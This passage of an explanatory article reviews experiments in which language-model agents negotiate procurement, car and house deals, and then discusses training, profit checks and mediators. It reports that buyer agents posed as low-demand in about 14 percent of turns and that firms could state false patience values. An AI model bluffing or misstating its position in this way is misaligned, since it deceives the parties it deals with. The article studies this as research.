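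Stated patience moved the split more than any of these choices. When each model negotiated against itself, buyers got 70.9 percent of the surplus if they were the patient side (0.9 against 0.4) and 40.2 percent if the seller was. Rubinstein's theory predicts the same direction but puts the buyer's equilibrium shares at about 91 and 13 percent, so the models responded to patience less than half as strongly as predicted. Liang and Xu attribute 90 percent of the explained variation in the split to patience. But the four factors in that calculation together explain only 15 percent of all the variation, so patience accounts for about 14 percent of the total. Most of the difference between negotiations comes from the particular model or from chance.

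An agent's patience is set by a discount factor in its prompt, so a firm could state a false one. Liang and Xu checked which stated factor would have earned a firm the most if its true factor was 0.9. All nine models did best on average with the true value when selling, but five did better with a lower value when buying, in some cases because they reached agreement sooner or more often. If the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did best as sellers with a stated factor of 0.9. These comparisons assume that the other agent believes the stated factor, which it had no reason to doubt because the number was in its own prompt. In a real negotiation, a firm's patience would be private information, and the other side would give less weight to any claim about it.

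### More reasoning for both sides

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, like Opus and Haiku, differ in other ways besides how much they compute. To isolate the effect of computation, Liang and Xu ran 240 negotiations with GPT-5.2 at each of three settings that control how much it reasons before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Rounds | Surplus before delay costs | Surplus after delay costs | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
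| Low | 2.95 | 97.2% | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| Medium | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% | 37.9% |
| High | 2.53 | 97.7% | 78.5% | 36.5% |

More reasoning led to faster agreement. It made no significant difference to the split or to the quality of the contracts, which were already close to the best possible. The evidence on the split is fairly weak, though, because individual shares varied so much. The buyer's share fell from 41.4 to 36.5 percent, but the margin of error on that drop is nearly 5 points either way, so the data fit anything from almost no effect to a shift of almost 10 points towards the seller.

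The test doesn't show what happens when one side reasons more than the other. Liang and Xu list a single effort level for each negotiation and no mixed pairs, so both agents apparently always had the same setting. An advantage that both sides share can cancel out, as Opus's effects on prices did in Project Deal. The benefits of extra reasoning could cancel out in the same way, and this test would not detect them.

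Liang and Xu used three effort settings for the buyer and three for the seller, but ran only the three of the nine combinations in which both sides had equal effort. Running the other six at the same sample size would take 1,440 negotiations, far fewer than they ran in total. Without those six, the experiment shows that computing power affects how quickly two agents agree, but not that the agent with more of it gets a better deal.

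### Knowing what the other side wants

In Liang and Xu's game, buyers that opened the talks revealed almost at once whether their demand was high or low, with first orders averaging 78 units for high demand and 42 for low. Another language model, which read the agents' private reasoning, judged that high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 13.8 percent of their turns. They did so most often when both sides were patient and least often when the buyer was impatient, although the theory gives an impatient buyer more reason to pretend. The models seem to have understood that a buyer might bluff without understanding when bluffing would help.

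*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this gap more directly. Two agents, both running on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one agent's prompt ranked the other's priorities. A skilled negotiator would use this ranking to give way on terms it cares little about and demand something valuable in return.

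The agents seemed to understand the lists, since more than 70 percent of the preferences that informed buyers attributed to the seller midway through the talks were correct. But informing the seller lowered its own average score from 0.45 to 0.40 and raised the buyer's from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the worst acceptable contract and 1 is the ideal one. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. For example, the price differed by less than 1,000 dollars between deals where the seller gave up its preferred model or interior and deals where the buyer did.

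These averages cover only completed deals, and the seller's drop is small enough to be due to chance. But talks also failed 22 percent of the time when the seller was informed, up from 13 percent. If failed talks count as zero, the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31, which is harder to attribute to chance, while the buyer's hardly changes. Informing only the buyer made little difference to either side.

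Cosentino and colleagues then had the agents write down, before each offer, what they would concede and what they would ask for in return. The contracts did not become more efficient, and the failure rate among informed agents rose from 13 to 20 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. The agreed price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. The difficulty may come from negotiating ten terms at once, since Cosentino and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models did exploit private information when they bargained over price alone.

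Agents can also fail to use a strong position. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house with copies of themselves in *LLM Rationalis?*. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Human pairs in the same situation typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus.

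Shah and colleagues then varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much time it had. A seller with a good alternative and plenty of time should get a higher price than one with neither. For three of the models, the median price was the same in both cases when the prompt also described the house and its neighbourhood. The fourth, o4-mini, sold for 226,300 dollars when the seller was strong and 235,000 when the seller was weak. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only small models, and newer ones have since replaced them all. The larger and later models in the procurement game did respond to patience, but too weakly.

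### Training agents to bargain

Training a model on whole negotiations may help more than giving it prompts that describe good tactics. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) tried such training for a single sale in which neither side knows the other's limit. They first held a tournament among five leading models. The figure of 15,000 simulated negotiations associated with Yale University, where most of the team works, comes from this tournament.

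The most successful model opened with extreme demands, conceded gradually, and got both the largest share of the surplus and the most deals. Models that conceded quickly as buyers got the smallest shares and the fewest deals. A seller who can make only one offer has to choose between a higher price and a better chance of a sale, but a seller who can lower the price in steps may not have to. By asking for 80 dollars, then 60, then 40, the seller can get 80 from a buyer who values the good at 90, and 40 from one who values it at 50. This works only if the first buyer doesn't wait for the price to fall, so the same strategy might earn less against opponents who had learned to expect it.

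Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small Qwen3 models in two stages. The models first learned to imitate sample negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. They then bargained repeatedly with a stronger model and received rewards based on the results. After this second stage, they made more deals but lost some of the surplus they had gained. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which did not distinguish between rightly walking away and accepting a bad deal, and suggest adding an explicit penalty for deals that lose money. Firms that train their own agents face a similar risk, since an agent rewarded mainly for closing deals will learn to close them on worse terms.

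### Profit checks and mediators

A firm can also leave its agent unchanged and have an ordinary program check each contract before signing. Liang and Xu consider such a check essential for the baseline models. It would have been easy to build for their game, because a short formula gives expected sales. The buyer's check needs the buyer's private demand figures, so it has to run on the buyer's side, and it can be wrong if those figures are wrong.

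A profit check prevents losses but doesn't secure a good share of the surplus. For an order of 40 units from a low-demand buyer, any payment between 1,200 and 2,161 dollars lets both sides at least break even, so both sides' checks would approve an agreement that gave either side the entire surplus. The checks would also add little to the total surplus. Before delay costs, the agents missed 4.56 percent of the possible surplus. Loss-making contracts accounted for 0.56 points of this, failed talks for 1.11, and poorly chosen terms for 2.89. A program that also suggested the best quantity could address the loss from poorly chosen terms, the largest part, if a high-demand buyer were willing to reveal its type by ordering 80 units.

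A mediator could achieve more, though none of these experiments included one. Suppose that in the procurement game the buyer confidentially reports its demand to a program, which orders the best quantity for that report and sets a payment that splits the surplus equally. With the game's numbers, an honest high-demand buyer gains 1,080 dollars. If it claimed low demand, it would get 40 units for 1,680 dollars and gain only 720. A low-demand buyer that claimed high demand would lose money. Both types therefore report honestly, and the parties get the full surplus without delay. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because everyone knows the seller's costs and that a trade is worthwhile.

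The rule doesn't have to split the surplus equally to keep a high-demand buyer honest, as long as it gives the buyer at least 20 percent. But a patient seller facing an impatient buyer may not agree to such a rule, because equilibrium bargaining would leave the buyer only about 13 percent. The seller might still accept if it expected its agent to bargain as these models did, since they left the impatient buyer with 40 percent.

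Real procurement would be harder to mediate. A supplier usually keeps its costs private, so a mediator would need honest reports from both sides, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem could apply if it was unclear whether any trade was worthwhile. Many contracts also have terms that no short formula can value. A mediator that used a language model to judge them might be biased towards one side, as the models in this experiment were when they bargained for themselves. Both firms would want to test it in each role before relying on it.
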